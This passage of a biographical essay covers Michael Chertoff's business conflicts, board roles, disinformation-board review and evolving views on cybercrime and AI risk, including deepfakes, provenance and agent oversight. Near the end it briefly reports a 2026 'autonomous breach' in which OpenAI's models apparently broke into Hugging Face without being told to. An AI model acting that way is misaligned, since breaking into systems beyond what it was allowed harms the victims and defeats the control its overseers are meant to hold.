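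Over the following week, Chertoff gave dozens of interviews calling for more full-body scanners, according to the *Washington Post* article *Ex-Homeland Security chief head said to abuse public trust* (Kindy, 2010). On 30 December he told CNN that the attack was "a very vivid lesson in the value of that machinery". When questioned on the same programme, he disclosed that a scanner manufacturer was a client of his firm. According to Gawker's *Why Is Michael Chertoff So Excited About Full-Body Scanners?*, he had refused to discuss the client list in an interview.

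InfluenceWatch, an online directory of political organisations and people, instead places the admission in a National Public Radio (NPR) interview, which took place the day before. But Kindy and Gawker, both writing within days of the events, treated the CNN answer as the first disclosure of the relationship. InfluenceWatch also dates the firm's founding to 2000, nine years too early.

On Friday 1 January the *Post* printed Kindy's article on page A7 and an opinion piece by Chertoff on page A15. Steve Benen, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, pointed out the coincidence and noted that Chertoff had dismissed sceptics as "privacy ideologues". Accounts differ on whether the opinion piece disclosed his interest. HuffPost's *Fear Pays* reported that he wrote it without disclosing that Rapiscan Systems, a Californian scanner maker, was a client. Boing Boing (2010) quoted the note at the foot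 of the piece, which listed "a manufacturer of body-imaging screening machines" among the firm's clients. Both accounts can be right, since the note did not name Rapiscan. *Post* readers who read the note could have learned of the conflict, unlike much of the audience for the earlier interviews.

Kate Hanni, founder of the passengers' group FlyersRights.org, which opposed the scanners, accused Chertoff of abusing the public's trust for private gain. She also called his premise that the machines would have detected this explosive a "pretense."

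Chertoff had supported scanners before he had any clients, so a client probably did not buy his opinion. DHS bought its first five from Rapiscan in 2005, the year he became Secretary. He told NPR that the department had later tested the machines and shown that they worked, did not slow the queues and could protect privacy. His earlier support does not answer the complaint about disclosure, because a listener deciding how far to trust a former Secretary would want to know that a manufacturer was paying his firm, even if he sincerely believed in the product.

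In the summer of 2009 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that screens passengers, paid Rapiscan $25 million for 150 scanners, or about $167,000 each. After the attack it announced that it would order 300 more, which would cost $50 million at that price. Rapiscan was the only company that qualified for the summer contract, but L-3 Communications had since qualified too, so Chertoff's campaign helped the industry but did not guarantee his client the order. Kindy did not report when Rapiscan hired the Chertoff Group or how much it paid.

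Hanni's technical doubt was reasonable. GAO told Congress in March 2010 that it was unclear whether the scanners would have caught Abdulmutallab's bomb. He had also boarded in Amsterdam, so equipment at American airports could not have screened him. Chertoff's assurance about privacy also proved doubtful for Rapiscan's machines. The company lost its TSA contract in 2013 after failing to deliver software to protect passengers' privacy, according to The Intercept's *TSA Body Scanner Lobbyist Takes Congressional Job Overseeing Spending* (2015).

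### Covington & Burling and the Firtash case

Chertoff joined Covington & Burling in March 2009 as senior of counsel, a title for an experienced lawyer who is not a partner. Allan Lengel reported on the crime-news site Tickle the Wire that Chertoff was looking forward to being "a working lawyer, not just … a rainmaker", someone who brings in clients for others to serve. He kept his legal and consulting businesses formally separate. He told Silverberg that practising law was the one thing he could not do in his consulting practice, though he gave that interview about the new consultancy in Covington's offices.

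At Covington & Burling, Chertoff advises clients facing investigation by the Justice Department, where he once ran the Criminal Division, or by the Securities and Exchange Commission. He also served as independent monitor of a national healthcare company under criminal and civil investigation, according to the firm. A monitor checks whether a company is keeping its promises to reform. The firm's biography of him does not name the company or any other client.

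His most contentious reported client is Dmytro Firtash, a Ukrainian billionaire who made his fortune reselling Russian gas to Ukraine. Austrian police arrested Firtash in Vienna in March 2014 at the United States' request. American prosecutors accused him of bribing Indian officials to secure a titanium project meant to supply Boeing. Firtash argued that the charges were political, which under Austrian law would bar his extradition. Austria's Supreme Court approved the extradition in June 2019, but a lower court then ruled that judges must hear his attempt to reopen the case, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Extradition Case of Dmytro Firtash, A Ukrainian Oligarch with Global Connections* (2019).

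The evidence that Chertoff belonged to the legal team fighting Firtash's extradition is thin. The usual source is an investigation that the Ukrainian journalist Serhii Leshchenko published in September 2015. Leshchenko's *The Firtash octopus*, in English, presents the wider subject as Western politicians and institutions welcoming an oligarch's money while he cleaned up his image. The Foreign Policy Research Institute named several of Firtash's lawyers, including a former Austrian justice minister and Lanny Davis, once an adviser to Bill Clinton, but not Chertoff. Its list was not meant to be complete, so it does not contradict Leshchenko. Chertoff probably did work on the case, but his role, his fee and how long he worked on it remain unclear.

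Defending a man against extradition is ordinary legal work and does not imply agreement with him. Leshchenko objected to the cumulative effect of so many prominent Westerners taking one oligarch's side. That is a fairer criticism of the former ministers whom Firtash hired for a "modernisation agency" in Vienna than of his defence lawyers, because an accused man needs legal representation.

### Company and non-profit boards

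Chertoff's largest corporate post was at BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems. Because the subsidiary has a foreign parent, its classified work for the Pentagon is governed by a security agreement that requires independent American directors. Its board elected Chertoff chairman in April 2012, according to Covington & Burling, though InfluenceWatch lists him as chairman from May.

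His departure is harder to date, but he most likely stepped down between May 2022 and August 2026. InfluenceWatch consulted a profile of him on BAE's website in May 2022, and by August 2026 The Chertoff Group's biography of him no longer mentioned BAE. An undated biography at the Milken Institute, a think tank, still called him chairman and also mentioned an appointment from 2018, so he served for at least six years.

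Chertoff became chairman of the trustees of Freedom House, which rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, in 2018. His consultancy's biography still lists him on the board, but Freedom House's own page lists him as an "emeritus board member", a courtesy title for someone who has left. The consultancy's page is probably out of date. The same biography lists him as a director of the Atlantic Council, a think tank on relations between America and Europe. According to InfluenceWatch, he was on the council's own list of directors in 2022.

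He has also been a director of Noblis, a non-profit government contractor, and of the technology companies Delta Risk and Edgewood Networks. He has sat on the advisory boards of at least five other companies, including Securonix, which sells software for detecting cyberattacks, and he has advised Truepic, which authenticates photographs. The biographies rarely include start or end dates for these smaller posts, and none lists his pay or shareholdings, so they are little help in judging whether he had a financial stake in a technology when he recommended it.

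### Party politics and the Disinformation Governance Board

Chertoff, a Republican, endorsed Hillary Clinton for president in 2016, although she had cast the only vote against making him a judge. In 2024 he backed Jon Bramnick, a fellow Republican running for governor of New Jersey. According to InfluenceWatch, he argued in a July 2020 *New York Times* article that the Trump administration was politicising DHS by intervening in protests in Portland, Oregon. His unpaid work has included co-chairing an immigration task force at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, as well as an American Bar Association task force and commissions on cyberspace and elections.

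This standing with both parties made him useful to Alejandro Mayorkas, President Biden's Homeland Security Secretary, in 2022. That April, DHS announced a Disinformation Governance Board, which was supposed to set safeguards for the department's years-old work against false information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board*. The department explained the board's purpose badly, and Republicans compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. DHS paused the board in May, and its director, Nina Jankowicz, resigned.

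Mayorkas asked Chertoff and Jamie Gorelick to review the plan on behalf of the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers. Gorelick had been deputy attorney general under President Bill Clinton, and in 1995 she wrote one of the memorandums behind the intelligence "wall" that the Patriot Act later removed.

Their subcommittee reported in July that the department did not need the board (Singh, 2022, *U.S. advisers say no need for Disinformation Governance Board*, Reuters). The subcommittee then considered what should replace the board. Chertoff told a council meeting in August that the final recommendations would focus on how to "properly define what is and is not disinformation", according to CyberScoop. The minutes also listed greater openness and public trust among the aims.

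The council adopted the final report unanimously on 24 August, and within hours Mayorkas abolished the board and cancelled its charter, according to The Washington Times (2022). The report still called the work of the department's existing branches on disinformation "critical", provided they followed the law and best practice, HSToday reported. Chertoff told The Washington Times that officials should be able to counter falsehoods that interfered with their own duties, but that they had no "red pencil to correct everything in the world that's not true".

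Critics who feared a government censor had won the abolition of a board meant to restrain the department's work on disinformation, but that work continued. Chertoff and Gorelick defended this outcome by arguing that clear definitions and openness could restrain officials without a separate board. The weakness of their argument was that the council was an advisory panel, so it could recommend those restraints but could not enforce them.

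## From cybercrime to AI security, 2001 to 2026

### Cybercrime before September 11

On 12 June 2001 Chertoff testified about cybercrime to a House subcommittee, in what he said was his second week as head of the Criminal Division. His written testimony, *Statement of Michael Chertoff* (2001), described two kinds of cybercrime. The first was old crimes, such as fraud, extortion and threats, that were moving online, where criminals could reach more victims and hide more easily. The second was new crimes against computers themselves, such as hacking, releasing viruses and flooding a machine with data until it stopped working.

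In one case, hackers from Russia and Eastern Europe broke into more than forty American banks and online businesses and stole over a million credit card numbers. They then threatened to publish the data or damage the companies' systems unless they were paid.

His most vivid example concerned critical infrastructure, the power, water, telephone and financial systems that the public depends on. He argued that a terrorist who wanted to blow up a dam would need tons of explosives and a way past armed guards, but a hacker in the dam's control network could open the floodgates by computer. Chertoff called this "not a purely hypothetical scenario", saying that a juvenile had once got into the computers that ran the Roosevelt Dam in Arizona. The technology site CNET reported in 2002 that the hacker was in fact 27, had broken into a water utility's network in 1994, and could never have controlled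 a dam. A real attack of this general kind took place in Australia in 2000, when a man used a laptop and a radio to release some 800,000 litres of sewage from a council's pumping stations.

Chertoff said the government needed expertise, partnerships and suitable legal powers. The Justice Department already had at least one prosecutor in each district who specialised in computer crime. The government needed partners because private companies built and owned the internet, and he said they had the "primary responsibility" for protecting it.

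He was more specific about the law. A 1986 law let investigators, with a court's approval, record where a call came from or went, but not its content. A court could authorise this only within its own district, but a single message might pass through several companies in different states. In one case prosecutors needed four orders to trace a hacker. Cable companies, which now sold internet access, feared that handing over customers' records would break a 1984 law written for cable television. The Melissa virus had caused at least tens of millions of dollars of damage, but its creator faced at most five years in prison.

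Congress dealt with all three problems in the Patriot Act that October. The Act let investigators use one court order to trace a communication across the country, put cable internet under the same rules as telephone service and raised the maximum sentences for hacking. These changes addressed complaints that prosecutors had made before September 11, mostly about ordinary computer crime. Chertoff deserves only some of the credit, because he had told the subcommittee that the complaints came from the department's career investigators and prosecutors, and that he was too new to recommend legislation himself. Staff probably also drafted much of his testimony.

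### *Exploding Data*

By 2017 Chertoff had overseen DHS's part in the 2008 federal cybersecurity initiative and spent eight years advising companies. He now talked less about catching hackers and more about the data they could steal. President Trump's commission on voter fraud was asking the states for voters' personal details. In an interview with the Aspen Institute, *Why Cybersecurity Is National Security* (2017), Chertoff warned that a central store of such data would attract foreign adversaries and identity thieves, and said the data would be less vulnerable if it were kept in many separate places. Trump dissolved the commission in January 2018, after many states refused to hand over the data.

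Chertoff also spoke about artificial intelligence as a tool in that interview, but did not mention any risk from AI itself. He expected AI to make sense of security data "at machine speed", to help border officers spot travellers with terrorist connections and to help agencies find disloyal insiders.

His book *Exploding Data* (2018) is about what the law should do when almost everything a person does leaves a digital record. He argued that nobody can stop the collection of data, that businesses collect more than governments do, and that collection helps to protect society. He therefore thought the law should make collection easier but put much stricter limits on who may inspect, analyse or use the results. He believed that privacy in the older sense of keeping facts about oneself hidden was nearly impossible to save, but that the law could still protect autonomy, a person's freedom to make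 choices without manipulation or coercion.

Limiting how data is used can be more practical than limiting its collection. A phone network, for example, has to know roughly where a phone is to connect a call, so a ban on collecting locations would be unworkable, but a limit on selling or searching them would not.

Limits on use do not protect data from thieves. The hackers who stole the government's background-check records would have succeeded however strictly the law limited officials' use of them. Chertoff himself warned of the same risk with the voter database. Limits on use are also easy to loosen in an emergency, when the data already exists and officials are under pressure to look at it. His argument works best for data that a service cannot avoid creating, and less well for data that someone chooses to gather or keep.

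### Rules for states and candidates

Chertoff was meanwhile working on international rules as co-chair of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group of former officials and technical experts founded in 2017. In a second Aspen interview, *A Former Secretary Makes the Case for the Department of Homeland Security* (2019), he compared the commission's task to the laws of war. He said countries do not bomb civilian power plants and ought to have similar rules for cyber conflict. The laws of war protect power plants less than he suggested. A power station that supplies an army can be a lawful target, and American aircraft knocked out much of Iraq's grid in 1991.

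The interviewer had asked whether a destabilising cyberattack that killed nobody would be an act of war. Chertoff did not answer yes or no. He wanted the United States to keep every response available, including diplomatic warnings, criminal indictments, sanctions, retaliatory cyberattacks and military strikes, and to choose one in proportion to the harm.

The commission's final report, published that November, proposed eight norms. Governments and private groups should not:

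- damage the "public core" of the internet, the shared systems that route traffic and translate names into addresses;
- disrupt the technical systems that elections depend on;
- tamper with products before they reach customers, if that could destabilise cyberspace;
- take over the public's devices to use in attacks.

Governments should have an open procedure for deciding when to reveal software flaws they have discovered, and should require basic security measures. Manufacturers should put security first and fix serious flaws promptly. Private companies should not hack back at their attackers.

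The European Union included the concept of a public core in its Cybersecurity Act of 2019. That is stronger evidence of influence than most such commissions have, though the concept came from a Dutch scholar, Dennis Broeders, and many commissioners promoted it. The norms are not binding, and Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

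In 2018 Chertoff and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, launched the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity. It asked candidates to pledge not to spread stolen or fabricated material, including deepfakes, which are AI-generated audio, images or video that pass for recordings of real people. Such a pledge restrains candidates who care about their reputations, but it does not constrain foreign intelligence services.

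### Three kinds of AI risk

Chertoff's work on AI risk became much more visible in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. That August the American Bar Association set up a task force on law and AI and named him one of its special advisors. In an interview he gave in that role, he discussed how courts could decide whether to admit video evidence that might be a deepfake, and how far lawyers may rely on AI to write a brief, according to The Chertoff Group's *Michael Chertoff appears on In AI We Trust Podcast*. Weeks later he told the television channel NewsNation that it was wise to set rules for deepfakes before "some real problem" came up, according to The Chertoff Group's *Michael Chertoff Weighs in on the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

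His fullest text on the subject is the *AI Forum statement* (2023), which he submitted on 6 November to a forum on AI and elections convened by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. It deals mainly with generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, sound or video. Chertoff treated dirty elections as an old problem, citing the accusations of crime and sexual misconduct in the 1800 contest between John Adams and Thomas Jefferson. He was concerned that AI would strengthen familiar methods and let an attacker combine them. An attacker could break into a trusted system, fill it with false material and send that material to the voters most likely to believe it.

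He divided the risks into the use of AI as a weapon, attacks on AI systems, and the harm that people cause unintentionally when they use AI. Before he applied these categories to elections, a Chertoff Group white paper had presented them, in nearly the same words, as a general framework for businesses. Chertoff put his name to the scheme, but colleagues may well have helped to write it.

**AI as a weapon** takes up most of the statement. Hackers could use AI to break into a campaign's e-mail, a voter register or a newsroom that reports results. The software company Retool had just described how an intruder phoned an employee in a colleague's cloned voice and gained access to its systems. Fraudsters had used a chatbot to impersonate people on Social Security and redirect their payments, and Chertoff thought similar methods might work against voter registration. As an example of disinformation,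 he cited a 2022 deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. He also feared that language models could search personal data and write a different persuasive falsehood for each voter.

Chertoff wrote that all three kinds of risk affect elections, but he gave no specific example of **attacks on AI systems**. The closest he came was an opening warning that someone might manipulate algorithms "to influence or disenfranchise voters". An attacker might, for example, corrupt the data behind a signature-checking program so that it rejected valid ballots from one district, but Chertoff did not describe such a case.

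Algorithms can cause harm even when used innocently. Some election offices use them to remove ineligible people from the voter rolls and to compare signatures on postal ballots. These programs help prevent fraud, but a wrong match can deprive an eligible citizen of a vote.

In his 2001 testimony, Chertoff distinguished crimes committed with computers from crimes against them. In 2023 he applied the same distinction to AI, as a weapon and as a target, and added harm from innocent use. His testimony had not covered such harm, because a prosecutor needs an offender. This addition is the clearest change in his thinking between the two texts, and it also changed his remedies. In 2001 he wanted better investigators and wider powers to trace criminals, whereas most of his 2023 proposals concerned what campaigns, companies and election offices should do before any crime took place.

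### His remedies, and Truepic

Chertoff saw a "potentially significant role" for content provenance in countering deepfakes. In a typical provenance system, the camera or editing program records when and how it made a file, calculates a short code from the file's contents, and digitally signs both. Anyone can later recalculate the code, and it won't match the original if even one pixel has changed since the signing. He mentioned watermarks, which are signals hidden in the image or sound itself, as an alternative.

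A news agency can use a provenance record to prove that its photograph is genuine, but these records are less useful against forgers. A foreign agent making a deepfake will leave the record out, and most genuine pictures lack one too, so a missing record proves little. The record also cannot show whether a genuine photograph has a misleading caption.

Chertoff had a stake in this recommendation. He advised Truepic, which sells provenance technology and helped found the coalition that wrote the main technical standard for it. He disclosed the connection at the end of the statement, along with his roles at the bar association and the election commission, and added that the Chertoff Group "works with companies interested in AI". Because he did not name those companies, senators could discount his advice on provenance but had no similar basis for discounting his other proposals. Still, he volunteered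 more than he had in his television interviews about body scanners.

He also wanted campaigns to disclose when they used AI to simulate images or to tailor messages to individual voters. He proposed that holders of large stores of personal data be required to say whether they analysed it with AI, and that lawmakers consider limits on using people's daily movements and habits for political messages without their consent. This applies the argument of *Exploding Data* to campaigns by restricting what people do with data that others have already collected.

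Chertoff also suggested that election offices use "liveness detection", software that checks for a living person in front of the camera, and compare identity documents with the issuing agency's records. Social media companies could verify their users. He acknowledged that anonymity protects free speech online, and he asked Congress to examine the advantages and drawbacks of requiring such checks. One drawback is that a legitimate voter with an out-of-date licence or a poor camera could fail them, which is the kind of harm to innocent people he had warned about.

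He asked the government to pay for research into detecting deepfakes. He thought detection had so far kept pace with forgery, but that the flaws in fakes were becoming too small to find. Small election offices could not afford their own security analysts and would have to rely on the companies that host their data. He also wanted a human to be the "final adjudicator" of any important decision that AI supports. This helps only if the official has time to check the software's results and reject them, and a clerk with thousands of flagged signatures and a deadline may simply approve them all.

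Events in 2024 supported part of Chertoff's forecast. That January, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote in the state's primary. Chertoff had listed discouraging turnout as one of the aims of such deception, but his statement was mainly about hostile states, and an American political consultant had arranged these calls. He was still concerned about deepfakes in May, when Lasky (2024) interviewed him for *Former DHS Secretary Michael Chertoff*. Deepfakes were less widespread that year than many people had feared. Meta reported that AI-made content was less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections.

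The statement had little visible effect on the rules. In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a plan for AI legislation that encouraged watermarks and provenance records for election material. Chertoff had encouraged both, but so had many other people. That September the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule on deepfakes in campaign advertising, and said that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covered them.

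### Guardrails for business

Around the time of the Senate statement, probably in autumn 2023, Chertoff published an article in Bloomberg Law as an advisor to the bar association's task force. The Chertoff Group's *Michael Chertoff in Bloomberg Law* quotes its three-part scheme of data, disclosure and decision-making, presumably the "Three D's" of AI governance that EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?* advertised for his podcast appearance. Chertoff wrote that companies should check that their data is accurate and that they have a legal right to use it, which they may lack if someone copied it from websites without the owners' consent. He also said they should disclose when AI has produced the text or video they display, and should never leave "a final decision that affects a human being" to AI.

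That last rule would be unworkable if taken literally. A bank's software blocks suspicious card payments within a second, and each block affects a customer, but no bank could have an employee approve every one. The standard in the Senate statement, which was human judgment only in important decisions, is more practical, though someone still has to decide which decisions are important.

In April 2025 Chertoff spoke in Washington at the launch of a report on technology competition with China, for which he had written the foreword. According to the Chertoff Group's transcript, *Michael Chertoff on U.S. Tech Strategy and Priorities*, he said that Americans had long treated national security and the economy separately, while China planned for them together. He said the United States had been playing checkers while China played go, a board game of slow encirclement, and that it needed to get "at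 least" to chess. He was particularly worried about the rare earths and other minerals in computer hardware, because China had used development aid to secure supplies of them. He also warned that quantum computers might break the encryption that protects private messages.

He was more balanced about AI than he had been in his Senate testimony. He said it could be used to persuade people and undermine security, but also to strengthen it. For example, AI could analyze freight companies' routes and communications to identify the companies most likely to carry smuggled drugs or people, so officers would not have to search cargo at random or delay every shipment. The same reasoning was behind his risk-based spending at DHS, and this use of AI was close to the one he had predicted in 2017. It also keeps a person in charge of the outcome, because an officer checks the cargo that the software selects.

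### AI agents and general intelligence

Chertoff and Adam Isles, the Chertoff Group's head of cybersecurity, later wrote an article for *Directors & Boards*, a magazine for company directors. The Chertoff Group's undated summary, *Effective AI Oversight*, shows that their attention had moved from deepfakes to agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Chertoff and Isles warned that an agent's errors can compound rapidly. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and nothing catches its mistakes, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

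They advised boards to assess what a particular system can do before choosing controls for it, to introduce it in phases, and to test it both during development and in use. They also said companies should automate much of the monitoring but require human approval at "high-impact points". This is a considerable retreat from the Bloomberg Law rule, and a sensible one, because an agent that had to wait for permission at every step would not save any work. The advice also suits the firm's business, since Isles counsels companies on AI assurance, the testing that the article recommends, and the summary ends by inviting readers to request a consultation.

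AI agents are also hard to place in Chertoff's 2023 categories, which sort risks by what people intended. In July 2026, according to its *Company and Industry News*, The Chertoff Group published a piece on what it called the "autonomous breach" by OpenAI's models of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Chertoff is not named as its author. If nobody told the models to break in, his scheme would class the incident as harm from innocent use, alongside a faulty signature check, although the victim had to deal with it as a cyberattack. Sorting risks by intent is less useful to a defender when the software chooses its own methods.

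In a footnote to the Senate statement, he had excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, because its development was "rather further in the future". That was a common view in 2023. By October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

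Chertoff does not appear to have revised the footnote, or to have written about humans losing control of advanced AI. He did speak about AI and national security at the bar association's annual conference on national security law, probably the one the American Bar Association held on 8 and 9 October 2026. In the Chertoff Group's account of that talk, he views security threats as "one connected landscape", much as he had described the economy and defence in 2025.
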